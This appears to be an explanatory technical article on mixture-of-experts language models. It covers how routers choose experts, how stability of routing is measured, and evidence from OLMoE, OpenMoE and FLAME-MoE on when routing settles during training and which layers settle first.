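# When Expert Routing Settles During Training, and How Stable It Is Across Layers and Contexts

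## What does a router decide, and what is a routing trace?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text and whose layers each contain many sub-networks, called experts. In each layer, a small component called the router picks a few experts to process each piece of text, so the model can store a great deal without running every expert at every step. *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 among the systems that use this design.

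Anyone who runs the model can log the router's choices. Some researchers hope to use these records to learn how a model reached its answer. How well that can work depends on whether the choices keep changing as training goes on, and whether the router sends the same word to the same experts in different sentences.

### Tokens, layers and experts

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of items. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state. At first, this list depends only on which vocabulary item the token is.

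The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it in two stages. The attention stage mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward stage works on each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with several smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only k of them. OLMoE, the open model behind much of the evidence on routing, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 per token, so there are about 4.4 billion possible sets of experts in every layer. Each token uses only 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters.

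The saving is real but smaller than those figures suggest. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that had the same number of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance after training on about a third as many tokens, but it processed tokens more slowly, so it still needed about half the training time.

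The word "expert" is misleading because nobody assigns an expert a subject. Each expert starts as a network with random weights or, in some models, as a copy of a network from a dense model, and any specialty it has comes from training.

### One token through four experts

The router itself is very simple. It is a table of weights, W, with one row per expert and as many columns as the hidden state has numbers. For a hidden state x it computes one score per expert:

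z = W x

The k experts with the highest scores form the expert set. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the share of a selected expert serves as its gate weight, g. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts only

Take a toy layer with four experts, k = 2, and a hidden state of three numbers, x = (2, 1, −1).

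| Expert | Row of W | Score z | Share after softmax | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 1.3 | 0.25 | yes |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | −0.9 | 0.03 | no |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.1, −0.3) | 2.0 | 0.50 | yes |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) | 1.2 | 0.22 | no |

Expert 1's score, for instance, is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.3. The expert set is {1, 3}. Suppose expert 3 turns x into (1, 0, 2) and expert 1 turns it into (0, 4, −2). The layer's output is then 0.50 × (1, 0, 2) + 0.25 × (0, 4, −2) = (0.5, 1, 0.5). The model adds this to the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

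Models differ in how they turn the selected shares into gate weights. OLMoE uses the shares unchanged, so the gate weights here would add up to only 0.75. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes out the routing of the Qwen3 models, which rescale the selected shares to add up to 1. The gate weights here would then be 0.67 and 0.33.

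The cutoff is abrupt. Expert 4 missed selection by 0.1 and contributes nothing, whereas in a smooth system it would count for nearly as much as expert 1. The router's only input is the hidden state x, so context can affect the choice only if attention has already written it into x.

### Load balancing

The formula does nothing to spread tokens evenly, so without some correction they concentrate on some experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on gets more training, improves, and so receives even more tokens. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), experts with few tokens receive too little signal to learn from, and experts with many become hardware bottlenecks.

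When Muennighoff and colleagues switched off balancing in a test run, every token in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later began to receive some tokens, but the others stayed almost unused. The model trained with balancing also predicted text better after only a few billion training tokens.

The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that developers add to the quantity that training minimises. Its usual form is

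L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of selections that went to expert i in a batch of text, and Pᵢ is the average share that softmax gave it. With four experts in perfect balance, every f and every P is 1/4 and L comes to 1. If two experts take everything in equal parts, L comes to 2. The fraction f is a count, which training cannot adjust directly, so the pressure acts through P: it lowers the scores of busy experts most.

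Developers multiply the penalty by a small weight, commonly 0.01. Too small a weight lets tokens concentrate on a few experts again, and too large a weight makes the model worse at predicting text. The penalty also produces a gradient for every row of W from every token, including the rows of experts that didn't process that token, which affects how distinct the rows can become.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replace the penalty with an adjustable bias for each expert, which the model adds to that expert's score before picking the top k. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens each expert received. It then changes each bias by a small fixed step, down if the expert received more tokens than average and up if it received fewer. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the gate weight still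 comes from the original score.

Suppose that in the toy layer expert 1 keeps getting too many tokens and expert 4 too few, and that the bias changes by 0.001 per batch. The sum adds the bias to the raw score z, as in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026). After 51 batches this sum is 1.249 for expert 1 and 1.251 for expert 4, so the expert set for the same x is now {3, 4}. Expert choices logged at two points in such a training run would differ even though neither W nor the hidden state had changed.

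In models with about a billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more than an equal share of tokens with the auxiliary loss, and 4% more with the bias. The bias also gave slightly better text prediction. OLMoE and the other two open models introduced below still use the auxiliary loss, all with a weight of 0.01, so most of what is known about when routing settles comes from models trained with it.

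Both methods keep the total load on each expert about equal, but a huge number of ways to divide the vocabulary among the experts would meet that requirement equally well. The rest of training determines which one a model ends up with.

### What a routing trace contains

A routing trace is the log of the routers' expert choices for a whole text. For one token in one layer of OLMoE, an entry might be {3, 11, 17, 20, 38, 41, 52, 60}. The token has 16 such entries, one per layer, which makes 16 × 8 = 128 expert choices. The numbers are only labels, so expert 17 in one layer has no connection with expert 17 in the next layer or in another model.

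Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, use "routing trace" more broadly, to mean the expert sets together with the gate weights and the scores of all experts, including those not selected. This makes the trace much larger. In OLMoE, the scores alone come to 64 × 16 = 1,024 numbers per token. A result obtained from the scores may not hold for the expert sets, so "routing trace" below means only the expert sets unless the scores are explicitly mentioned.

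*EPIC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calculates the size of a trace by multiplying the number of responses, their length, the number of layers with experts, k, and the bytes per entry. At one byte per choice, the trace of a text that fills OLMoE's 4,096-token window takes up half a megabyte, roughly thirty times the size of the text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with 48 layers and 8 selected experts in each, has 384 choices per token. For a training batch of 512 responses at the maximum length of 18,432 tokens, *EPIC* puts the trace at 3.4 gigabytes with one-byte entries and 13.5 with four-byte ones. A trace's size is a poor measure of how much information it adds to the text, since the trace would add none if the text alone determined every choice.

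Anyone with a model's weights can record a routing trace with little work. *Cacheable by Design* (2026) did so by adding about 120 lines of code to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, without changing the weights.

A routing trace doesn't record why the router made each choice. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, point out that conventional routers keep no record of how influences from earlier layers add up to a later selection. An auditor can see that a token went to expert 17, but has to find out by other means what in the hidden state led to that choice.

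### The open models, and why their checkpoints matter

Most of the evidence about routing during training comes from three families of models. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained OLMoE on 5.1 trillion tokens and published its weights, data, code and logs. OpenMoE (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier design whose main version has experts in only every sixth layer. FLAME-MoE, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a set of seven smaller research models released with routing traces. FLAME-MoE uses eight experts per token, but two of them are "shared", meaning that every token goes through them, so the router chooses only the other six.

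| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OpenMoE-8B | FLAME-MoE, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total / active | 6.9B / 1.3B | 8.7B / 2.6B | 10.3B / 1.7B |
| Layers with experts | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| Experts per layer | 64 | 32 | 64, of which 2 shared |
| Chosen per token and layer | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Choices per token | 128 | 8 | 102 |
| Training tokens | 5.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 23 billion |
| Public checkpoints | every 5,000 steps | every 200 billion tokens | 10, evenly spaced |

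The last row of the table matters most. Without several checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training, nobody outside the developer can tell when routing stopped changing. When Xue and colleagues tried to extend their findings to Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, they had to drop the question of early routing because only the finished models were available for download.

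Checkpoint spacing also matters. OpenMoE's first checkpoint comes after nearly a fifth of training, so any earlier changes in routing are lost. Its team had limited storage and did not expect routing to settle so early. OLMoE's checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, less than half a percent of its training run.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) follows 56 public checkpoints: 43 of OLMoE, seven of OpenMoE and six of Instella-MoE. All checkpoints in a family process the same tokens, so any difference between them must come from the weights. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the public checkpoints of this 16-billion-parameter model cover every major stage of training, through reinforcement learning. The older releases mostly lack this coverage.

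### Three meanings of "stable"

Routing is stable across training time if a token in the same text goes to the same experts at two checkpoints, for example to experts 1 and 3 both halfway through training and at the end. A token's routing can change because the router's own weights change, or because the layers below change and produce a different router input x.

An auditor needs this kind of stability to reuse earlier work. Suppose a researcher studies one checkpoint and labels an expert in layer 9 "arithmetic". If the developer trains the model further and the routing shifts, the label may no longer fit the tokens that expert receives.

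Stability across contexts is how consistently one checkpoint routes the same token in different contexts, such as "bank" near a river and "bank" near a loan. This is separate from whether routing has settled during training. A router whose weights no longer change can still send the two occurrences to different experts, because their hidden states differ.

Some variation in routing across contexts is useful to an auditor. If a word such as "bank" went to the same experts in every context, a lookup table could produce the trace from the text, and the trace would add no information. There is evidence that routing carries more information than this. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng used the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B to tell, far better than chance, whether the model was planning, deriving a result or checking its work. But if routing were too sensitive to context, no short label would fit an expert.

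Stability across repeated runs means that one checkpoint produces the same trace when it processes the same text twice. The two traces would be identical if computers did exact arithmetic, but they round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, the software or the number of requests the machine is handling. Rounding is too small to close the gap of 0.1 between experts 1 and 4 in the toy layer, but it could reverse a gap of 0.0001, and near-ties at the cutoff are common with 64 or 128 experts in every layer. When Ma and colleagues ran the same mathematical texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two different programs, 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer.

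Two auditors who run the same text through the same model should get the same trace, or at least know how large a difference to expect from rounding alone. Otherwise they can't tell a meaningful change in routing from noise.

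## How is the stability of routing measured?

To measure how routing changes during training, researchers run the same text through several checkpoints and record which experts are chosen for each token. Muennighoff and colleagues used a random 0.5% of the validation set of C4, a large collection of web pages. Published measures differ in which checkpoints they compare and what they count as a change, so two papers can report very different percentages for the same behaviour.

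### Router saturation

Router saturation compares each checkpoint with the final one. Muennighoff and colleagues define it as

S(t) = (1/M) Σ |Aᵢ(t) ∩ Aᵢ(T)| / k, summed over all M tokens

Here Aᵢ(t) is the set of k experts that the router selects for token i at checkpoint t, T is the final checkpoint, and |Aᵢ(t) ∩ Aᵢ(T)| is the number of experts in both sets. If a token goes to experts {1, 3} halfway through training and to {1, 4} at the end, it contributes 50% to the halfway average. Each layer has its own average.

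Researchers can also apply the formula to fewer experts than the router selects. With k = 1, it gives the share of tokens whose highest-scoring expert is already the same as at the end of training. Kang and colleagues report saturation in FLAME-MoE for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. The results can differ across values of k because an expert can stay among the top eight while another overtakes it for first place.

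### The chance level

Two unrelated routers would sometimes agree by chance. If the final set has 8 of 64 experts and another router picks 8 at random, each pick has an 8/64 chance of being in the final set. On average, the two sets share one expert and saturation is 12.5%. For the top expert alone, the chance level is 1/64, or 1.6%.

A simple correction puts chance at 0% and perfect agreement at 100%. It subtracts the chance level c and divides by the room above it:

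corrected S = (S − c) / (1 − c)

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) applies the same correction to benchmark scores.

In OLMoE, saturation reaches up to about 60% after 1% of pretraining and up to about 80% after 40%. Correcting for the 12.5% overlap expected by chance lowers the 60% to (0.60 − 0.125) / 0.875, or 54%, and the 80% to 77%. The 54% means roughly that saturation would be 60% if 54% of the choices had settled for good and the router made the rest at random. For the top expert alone, the correction would lower a saturation of 60% only to 59%.

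The figure of 12.5% assumes that all experts are equally popular. More generally, the chance level is

c = (1/k) Σ pⱼ², summed over all experts

where pⱼ is the share of tokens whose expert set contains expert j. If half of the 64 experts each received three times as many tokens as each of the others, c would rise to 15.6%. Load is fairly even on broad web text such as C4, so 12.5% is a good approximation there. On a narrow kind of text, a few experts can dominate and push the chance level much higher.

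### What 60% saturation means

With eight experts per token, 60% saturation means that, on average, a token already has 4.8 of its final experts and about three will still change.

Muennighoff and colleagues write of this result that the model "already uses the same 8 experts" as at the end of pretraining. The result doesn't establish that most tokens have their complete final set, though the wording could easily be read that way. If each of the eight experts independently had a 60% chance of being in the final set, only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of tokens would have all eight. At 80% saturation, the figure would be 17%.

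The eight choices are probably not independent. Some tokens may settle completely while others keep changing experts, in which case more than 1.7% of tokens would have all eight of their final experts. An average of 60% could mean that every token has four or five of its final experts, or that 60% of tokens have all eight and the rest have none. Counting tokens by how many of their final experts they have would distinguish these cases, but the published saturation curves give only averages.

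The right figure for an auditor depends on what the auditor is doing. The 60% figure is relevant to labeling a single expert, because such a label relies on individual routing choices. A method that uses the whole set of eight experts to identify a kind of reasoning works only if all eight stay the same, so it could fail for nearly every token at the same checkpoint.

### The final checkpoint as a reference

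Saturation is always 100% at the last checkpoint, even if routing was still changing quickly when training stopped, because the formula compares that checkpoint with itself. If OLMoE's developers had stopped training at 40% of the run, the checkpoint that now scores up to about 80% would score 100%.

Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at the end of training adds to the problem. OLMoE's learning rate fell to zero over the last 100 billion tokens, so its routing could hardly change just before the end, even if it would have changed in a longer run. High saturation near the end is therefore weak evidence that routing has settled. High saturation after 1% of training is much stronger evidence, because almost the whole run still lies between that checkpoint and the final one.

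### Agreement between neighbouring checkpoints

A measure can avoid the final checkpoint by comparing each checkpoint with the previous one. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, did this for the top expert:

C(t) = share of tokens for which eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(t − 1), averaged over layers

where eᵢ(t) is the expert with the highest score for token i at checkpoint t. With 64 experts, chance is again 1.6%. Their test text had 16,384 tokens of web pages in eight sequences. That is plenty of tokens for a precise average, but eight sequences cover few topics.

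Measured stability depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose that every 200 steps a random 5% of tokens change their top expert and never return to an earlier one. Checkpoints 200 steps apart then agree on 95% of tokens, while checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in the same run agree on 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Jha and colleagues saved checkpoints every 200 steps for some models and every 1,000 for others, and compare only runs with the same spacing.

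Small changes add up. In the same imaginary run, only 36% of tokens would still have their original top expert after 20 intervals, although agreement between neighbouring checkpoints never fell below 95%. In the runs of Jha and colleagues, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end, and the smaller updates alone would raise the agreement.

Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *On DeepSeekMoE*, use a version for whole expert sets, the router change rate:

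R(t) = (1/M) Σ |Aᵢ(t + 1) \ Aᵢ(t)| / k

The backslash denotes the experts in the new set that are not in the old one. Selecting 8 of 64 experts at random would give a change rate of 87.5%.

An invented example shows how far this measure and saturation can differ. It follows one token in two layers over five checkpoints, with k = 2. The change rate in each row is for the step from the previous checkpoint.

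| Checkpoint | Layer A: experts | Change rate | Saturation | Layer B: experts | Change rate | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | – | 100% | {1, 2} | – | 0% |
| 2 | {1, 3} | 50% | 50% | {2, 3} | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | {1, 2} | 50% | 100% | {3, 4} | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | {1, 3} | 50% | 50% | {4, 5} | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | {1, 2} | 50% | 100% | {5, 6} | 50% | 100% |

The change rate is the same in both layers, but in layer A the token always uses expert 1 and only alternates between experts 2 and 3, perhaps because their scores are nearly tied. In layer B, the token's original experts are gradually replaced until none remain. A label written for expert 1 at the first checkpoint would still apply to this token at the last checkpoint in layer A, but not in layer B.

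Nguyen and colleagues found a milder form of this disagreement in models with 679 million parameters. The first layer approached its final routing much more slowly than the other layers, yet its change rate differed only slightly from theirs. They conclude that routing in the first layer is stable despite its slow saturation. But the same pattern would appear if changes in the first layer accumulated, as in layer B, while changes in the other layers partly reversed.

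Comparing every pair of checkpoints can reveal such drift. *Expert Threshold Routing* makes this comparison for standard top-k routing and for a rule by which each expert accepts any token that scores above a running threshold. With standard routing, agreement stayed high between nearby checkpoints but fell more over the longest gaps than it did with the threshold rule. The paper's standard models balanced load with an adjustable bias instead of an auxiliary loss, so the result may not apply to OLMoE.

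### The last change

A stricter measure asks when each token's expert changes for the last time:

Lᵢ = the last step t at which eᵢ(t) ≠ eᵢ(T)

*StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) calls this the last fluctuation step. A single late switch makes a token count as unsettled up to that point. In both layers of the invented example, checkpoint 4 is the last one whose set differs from the final set, so this measure can't separate swinging from drifting either. Closer checkpoints can also give a later result, because widely spaced ones may miss a change and its reversal.

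The timing of each token's last change of expert gives a lower bound on saturation. In a model with one expert per token, Dai and colleagues found that 40.9% of tokens changed expert at least once after the first 20% of training. The other 59.1% already had their final expert and kept it, so saturation at that point was at least 59.1%. It may have been higher, since some of the 40.9% may have had their final expert then, lost it and regained it later.

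### Jaccard similarity

When researchers compare two occurrences of a word in different sentences, neither expert set is the "final" one. They often use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of experts two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If both sets have k experts and share m of them, the formula becomes

J = m / (2k − m), or, solved for m, m = 2kJ / (1 + J)

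Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of experts kept, except when the two sets are identical or have no experts in common. The table converts between the two measures for a router that selects 8 of 64 experts.

| Experts shared, of 8 | Share kept | Share corrected for chance | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chance) | 12.5% | 0% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 50% | 43% | 0.33 |
| 4.8 | 60% | 54% | 0.43 |
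| 6.4 | 80% | 77% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The conversion is exact for one pair of sets, but converting a mean over many pairs gives only an upper limit on the average number of experts kept. For example, if half the tokens keep all eight experts and half keep none, the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.5, which converts to 5.3 experts, although the true average is 4. *Expert Threshold Routing* uses a pooled version, which adds up the shared experts over all tokens and layers and divides by the summed sizes of the unions. In this example the pooled value is 0.33, which converts correctly to 4.

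The chance level falls as the number of experts grows. Two random sets of 8 from 256 share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.25/15.75, or about 0.016. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, use this baseline for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. They had the model write many programs from one prompt. When the same token appeared in two programs that compiled to the same machine instructions, the mean similarity was 0.649, which they describe as 40 times random.

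That value corresponds to sharing at most 6.3 of 8 experts, which is 25 times the 0.25 expected by chance. The ratio to chance depends on which measure is used, so the number of shared experts is easier to interpret.

The baseline is also too low for this text. In layer 14, one expert was selected for 67% of tokens, and another was never selected. With such uneven selection, two unrelated tokens would share at least 0.66 experts on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.04. The measured 0.649 is still far above that, but a similarity of 0.05 in that layer would be little evidence of stable routing.

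### Vocabulary specialisation

Vocabulary specialisation looks at a single checkpoint and asks how consistently one vocabulary item goes to one expert. Muennighoff and colleagues define it as

V(j, x) = n(x, j) / n(x)

where n(x) is the number of times vocabulary item x occurs in the text and n(x, j) is how many of those occurrences go to expert j. If "bank" occurs 200 times and expert 17 is in its set 150 times, the value is 75%. Chance is 12.5% when all eight selected experts count and 1.6% when only the top expert does. In a second variant, x is the token the model is about to predict instead of the one it has just read.

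Rare words get high specialisation values by chance. A word that occurs once always has 100% specialisation for its top expert. If a word occurs ten times and each occurrence is routed at random to one of 64 experts, there is a 52% chance that at least one expert receives two or more occurrences, which gives a value of 20% or higher. When Muennighoff and colleagues list the words that individual experts prefer, they leave out those with fewer than ten occurrences, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

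The measure is also a weak indicator of stability during training. If all occurrences of "bank" that went to expert 17 later went to expert 23, the highest value for "bank" would stay at 75% while saturation fell. Even if that value were 100%, the other seven experts in the set could differ from one sentence to the next.

Kang and colleagues computed the same score at several checkpoints. For each expert they studied, they picked the two vocabulary items with the highest scores at the end of training and traced those items' scores back through earlier checkpoints. The scores rose steadily during training. Part of that rise comes from the selection method, which favors items whose scores happened to peak at the end. A random sample of vocabulary items would be less biased.

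### Changes within an unchanged expert set

Saturation, Jaccard similarity and the router change rate depend only on which experts the router selects. As Muennighoff and colleagues note, the router can keep adjusting the gate weights even at 100% saturation.

In the toy layer with four experts, expert 3 had a gate weight of 0.50 and expert 1 had 0.25, and the layer's output was (0.5, 1, 0.5). If further training changed these weights to 0.30 and 0.45, the output would become (0.3, 1.8, −0.3). The expert set would still be {1, 3}, so saturation would not change. Agreement on the top expert would detect this change, because expert 1 would now have the larger weight, but it would not detect a change to 0.40 and 0.35, because expert 3 would still have the larger weight.

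Replacing a selected expert whose gate weight is 0.01 lowers saturation as much as replacing one whose weight is 0.50, though it usually changes the output far less. Weighting each expert by its gate weight would correct for this, but it would require logging the gate weights as well as the expert sets.

An expert's weights can change without affecting any of these measures, as long as the router's choices stay the same. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tracks such changes by ranking the neurons inside the experts by importance and comparing the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints.

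## How early in training do routers settle, and which layers settle first?

In the open models whose checkpoints researchers have compared, much of the final routing is in place very early in training. In OLMoE, up to about 60% of expert choices match the final ones after less than 0.5% of training. The rest settle far more slowly, and some are still changing after trillions of tokens. Later layers generally settle before earlier ones, and the first layer can settle much later than the rest.

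### Two word pieces in OpenMoE

Xue and colleagues made an early observation of this kind in OpenMoE. For two tokens, "ed" and "an", they plotted the share of occurrences that each expert received at several checkpoints. Each token's plots overlapped almost completely across checkpoints.

The overlap is more striking because the training setup changed in between. After 780 billion of the 1.1 trillion training tokens, the team cut code from 52% to 15% of the data. It also replaced a mixed training objective, in which the model often had to fill in missing stretches of text, with ordinary next-token prediction. The new task was harder and the model's accuracy at predicting tokens fell noticeably, but the two items kept going to the same experts.

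Xue and colleagues infer that the router probably learns its choices around the warmup stage, when the learning rate climbs to its peak at the start of training. Their checkpoints can't confirm this because the first one comes only after about 100,000 steps. The plots show only that the routing of these two items hardly changed over the last four fifths of the run.

Even that conclusion depends on how heavily an item is routed to one expert, because the plots show totals rather than individual occurrences. If an expert receives 90% of the occurrences of "ed" at both checkpoints, at least 80% of the occurrences must go to it both times. If it receives 50% at both, the two halves might not overlap at all. Both items were routed heavily to a few experts, which strengthens the conclusion, but they are only two items from a vocabulary of about 256,000. Unless stated otherwise, the paper's plots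 also show only one of the model's four layers with experts.

### The first 20 billion tokens

Jha and colleagues provide the best evidence about the very start of training, from much smaller models with 80 million active parameters. They saved checkpoints every 200 steps. At step 200, the router chose the same top expert as the untrained router about 1 time in 64, the rate expected by chance. The untrained router's random choices therefore had almost no lasting effect.

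Between steps 200 and 400, 60% of tokens kept their top expert, and between steps 400 and 600, more than 75% did. At most 40% changed in the first interval and 25% in the second, so at least 35% had the same top expert at all three steps. The share of tokens that kept their top expert was above 90% for the second half of training and above 95% at the end. Each step processed about a million tokens, so much of the routing in these models formed between 200 million and 600 million tokens.

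The paper places step 400 at 10% of training, but its step numbers are more reliable than that percentage, which doesn't fit its own settings. At a million tokens per step, an 80-million-parameter model takes about 1,526 steps to train on its 1.6 billion tokens, so step 400 falls at 26%. The 10% would fit the 200-million-parameter models, which trained on 4 billion tokens. The paper also lists a warmup of 2,000 steps, which is longer than the entire run of an 80-million-parameter model, so at least one of the listed settings can't apply to models of that size.

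Jha and colleagues report similar patterns at every size they trained, up to 1 billion active parameters, but their curves over time cover only the smallest size. For the 200-million-parameter models, they show the agreement at the end of training. Models with fewer experts were slightly more stable, which is partly expected because their routers have fewer alternatives to switch to.

Routing can drift gradually even when neighbouring checkpoints agree closely, so OLMoE's saturation figures, which compare four earlier checkpoints with the final one, are better evidence that early choices last. Muennighoff and colleagues found saturation of up to about 60% at the first of these checkpoints, after 5,000 steps or 20 billion tokens.

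They label this checkpoint "1%" of pretraining, but 20 billion out of 5,133 billion tokens is 0.4%. This makes the result stronger, since up to 60% of choices matched the final ones with more than 99% of training left.

People quoting this figure can easily leave out the words "up to". The figure describes the layers that had settled most, so the average over all 16 layers must be lower.

### The slow remainder

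After this fast start, OLMoE's routing settled much more slowly. If saturation began at the chance level of 12.5%, it rose by up to 47 points over the first 20 billion tokens, then by only about 20 more over the next two trillion, which brought the run to its 40% mark. That is more than 200 times slower per token, although the highest values at the two checkpoints may come from different layers.

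Between 40% of training and the end, even the most settled layers replaced an average of 1.6 of each token's 8 experts. If an auditor labeled experts at 40% and reused the labels on the finished model, at least a fifth of the routing choices would have changed in between.

*Ban&Pick* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adjusting expert selection in finished models, correctly credits OLMoE with the 60% after 1% of pretraining but wrongly credits OpenMoE with the 80% after 40%. The 80% also comes from OLMoE, while OpenMoE's finding was the overlap between plots described above. The error makes one training run look like two independent measurements that agree. *Ban&Pick* also omits the "up to" from both figures.

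The paper also says that how often the router selects each expert is frozen after the early phase, and argues that the router therefore underuses experts that become very capable later. The saturation figures don't establish this freeze, because they show many individual choices still changing and don't measure how often the router selects each expert overall. The paper's method could still work, since the evidence for it is that finished models are more accurate on tests.

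FLAME-MoE covers a whole run more evenly, though the run is much shorter. Kang and colleagues saved ten checkpoints of the largest model, from about step 1,100 to step 11,029, and most layers had passed 70% saturation by the midpoint. The paper describes a sharp rise within the first few thousand steps, but only two or three of the checkpoints fall in that period.

In most layers, over 70% of the routers' choices at the midpoint of training matched their choices at the end. Small weight updates can't explain this agreement, because the learning rate in these runs stayed at its peak for most of the second half. It rose during the first 1% of steps, stayed constant until 90%, and fell only over the last 10%.

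### Percentages of very different runs

The four sets of measurements are hard to compare because "10% of training" can mean a hundred million tokens or half a trillion.

| Models | Tokens in the run | Earliest checkpoint compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE-8B | 1.1 trillion | 200 billion at the earliest (18%) | Experts receiving two vocabulary items | Almost the same at all checkpoints |
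| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion (0.4%) | Top-8 saturation | Up to about 60% at the first checkpoint, up to about 80% at 40% |
| FLAME-MoE, largest | 23 billion | 2.3 billion (10%) | Saturation for several values of k | Over 70% in most layers at 50% |
| 80-million-parameter models of Jha and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 0.2 billion (5% or 13%) | Agreement with the previous checkpoint | Chance at step 200, 60% at step 400, above 95% at the end |

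FLAME-MoE's entire training run is about as long as OLMoE's training up to its first checkpoint. FLAME-MoE reaches its midpoint after 12 billion tokens, while OLMoE's "1%" point comes after 20 billion. So although FLAME-MoE seems to settle later as a percentage of training, it was measured after fewer tokens.

FLAME-MoE's 70% measures how similar routing stayed over another 12 billion tokens of training, while OLMoE's 60% covers another 5.1 trillion, more than 400 times as many. OLMoE's result is therefore stronger evidence that early choices last, even though its percentage is lower. If Kang and colleagues had continued training FLAME-MoE for trillions of tokens, its routing at 12 billion tokens would probably have matched the new final checkpoint less well.

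The choice of time axis also affects how sudden the settling looks. Plotted against the percentage of training completed, OLMoE's saturation rises sharply and then almost levels off. But the number of training tokens grows a hundredfold between the first checkpoint and the 40% mark, so saturation rises by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. That rise would look steady on a logarithmic axis, although there are too few checkpoints to establish the shape of the curve.

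An auditor mainly needs to know how much more training a model will get after the expert labels are written. The percentage of the run completed is a poor guide to this, particularly if the developer later extends the run.

### Later layers settle first

In OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in later layers saturates earlier in pretraining. In FLAME-MoE, Kang and colleagues also found that deeper layers generally saturate faster than shallow ones.

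OLMoE's first layer (layer 0) is an outlier even from this trend, settling much more slowly than all the others. This is surprising because the hidden state entering this layer still depends mainly on the token's identity, so routing would seem to be simplest there.

FLAME-MoE provides no evidence on whether such an outlier is normal, because its first layer is dense and its experts and routers start at layer 2. Its shallow layers still lag, so the order by depth doesn't depend on having experts in the first layer.

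The first layer also settled slowly in the 679-million-parameter models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on 26.2 billion tokens, which suggests that OLMoE's slow layer 0 is not just an accident of one training run. Nguyen and colleagues compared four designs, with and without shared experts, and with gate weights from either softmax or a sigmoid function, which scores each expert independently.

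The slow first layer can also upset load balancing, because when tokens keep changing experts, one expert can suddenly receive far more of them than the others. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this is why DeepSeekMoE leaves experts out of the first layer, where it found that load balancing converged more slowly. In models built this way, the layer most likely to settle last has no routing to record.

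The other two studies provide little evidence about depth. Jha and colleagues averaged their agreement figures over all layers. Xue and colleagues saw no significant differences between layers in the routing they plotted, but didn't compare how quickly the layers settled.

Layer 18, the deepest layer of the largest FLAME-MoE model, kept changing even while its routing settled faster than that of other layers. Kang and colleagues also measured co-activation, the share of one expert's tokens that a second expert processes too. In layer 18, the highest co-activation for any pair of experts rose from 0.51 at 10% of training to 0.70 at the end. The trends were weaker in shallower layers.

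The value of 0.70 means that one expert shares 70% of its tokens with another. A researcher who labeled the two experts separately at the first checkpoint might find by the end of training that they mostly respond to the same text. A change confined to a few pairs of experts would barely affect saturation averaged over all tokens.

Because layers differ so much, a single saturation figure for a whole model can overstate how durable labels are in the first layers and understate it in the last layers. An auditor who reuses labels from an earlier checkpoint is safer starting with the deep layers.

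### Does the top expert settle sooner or later than the others?

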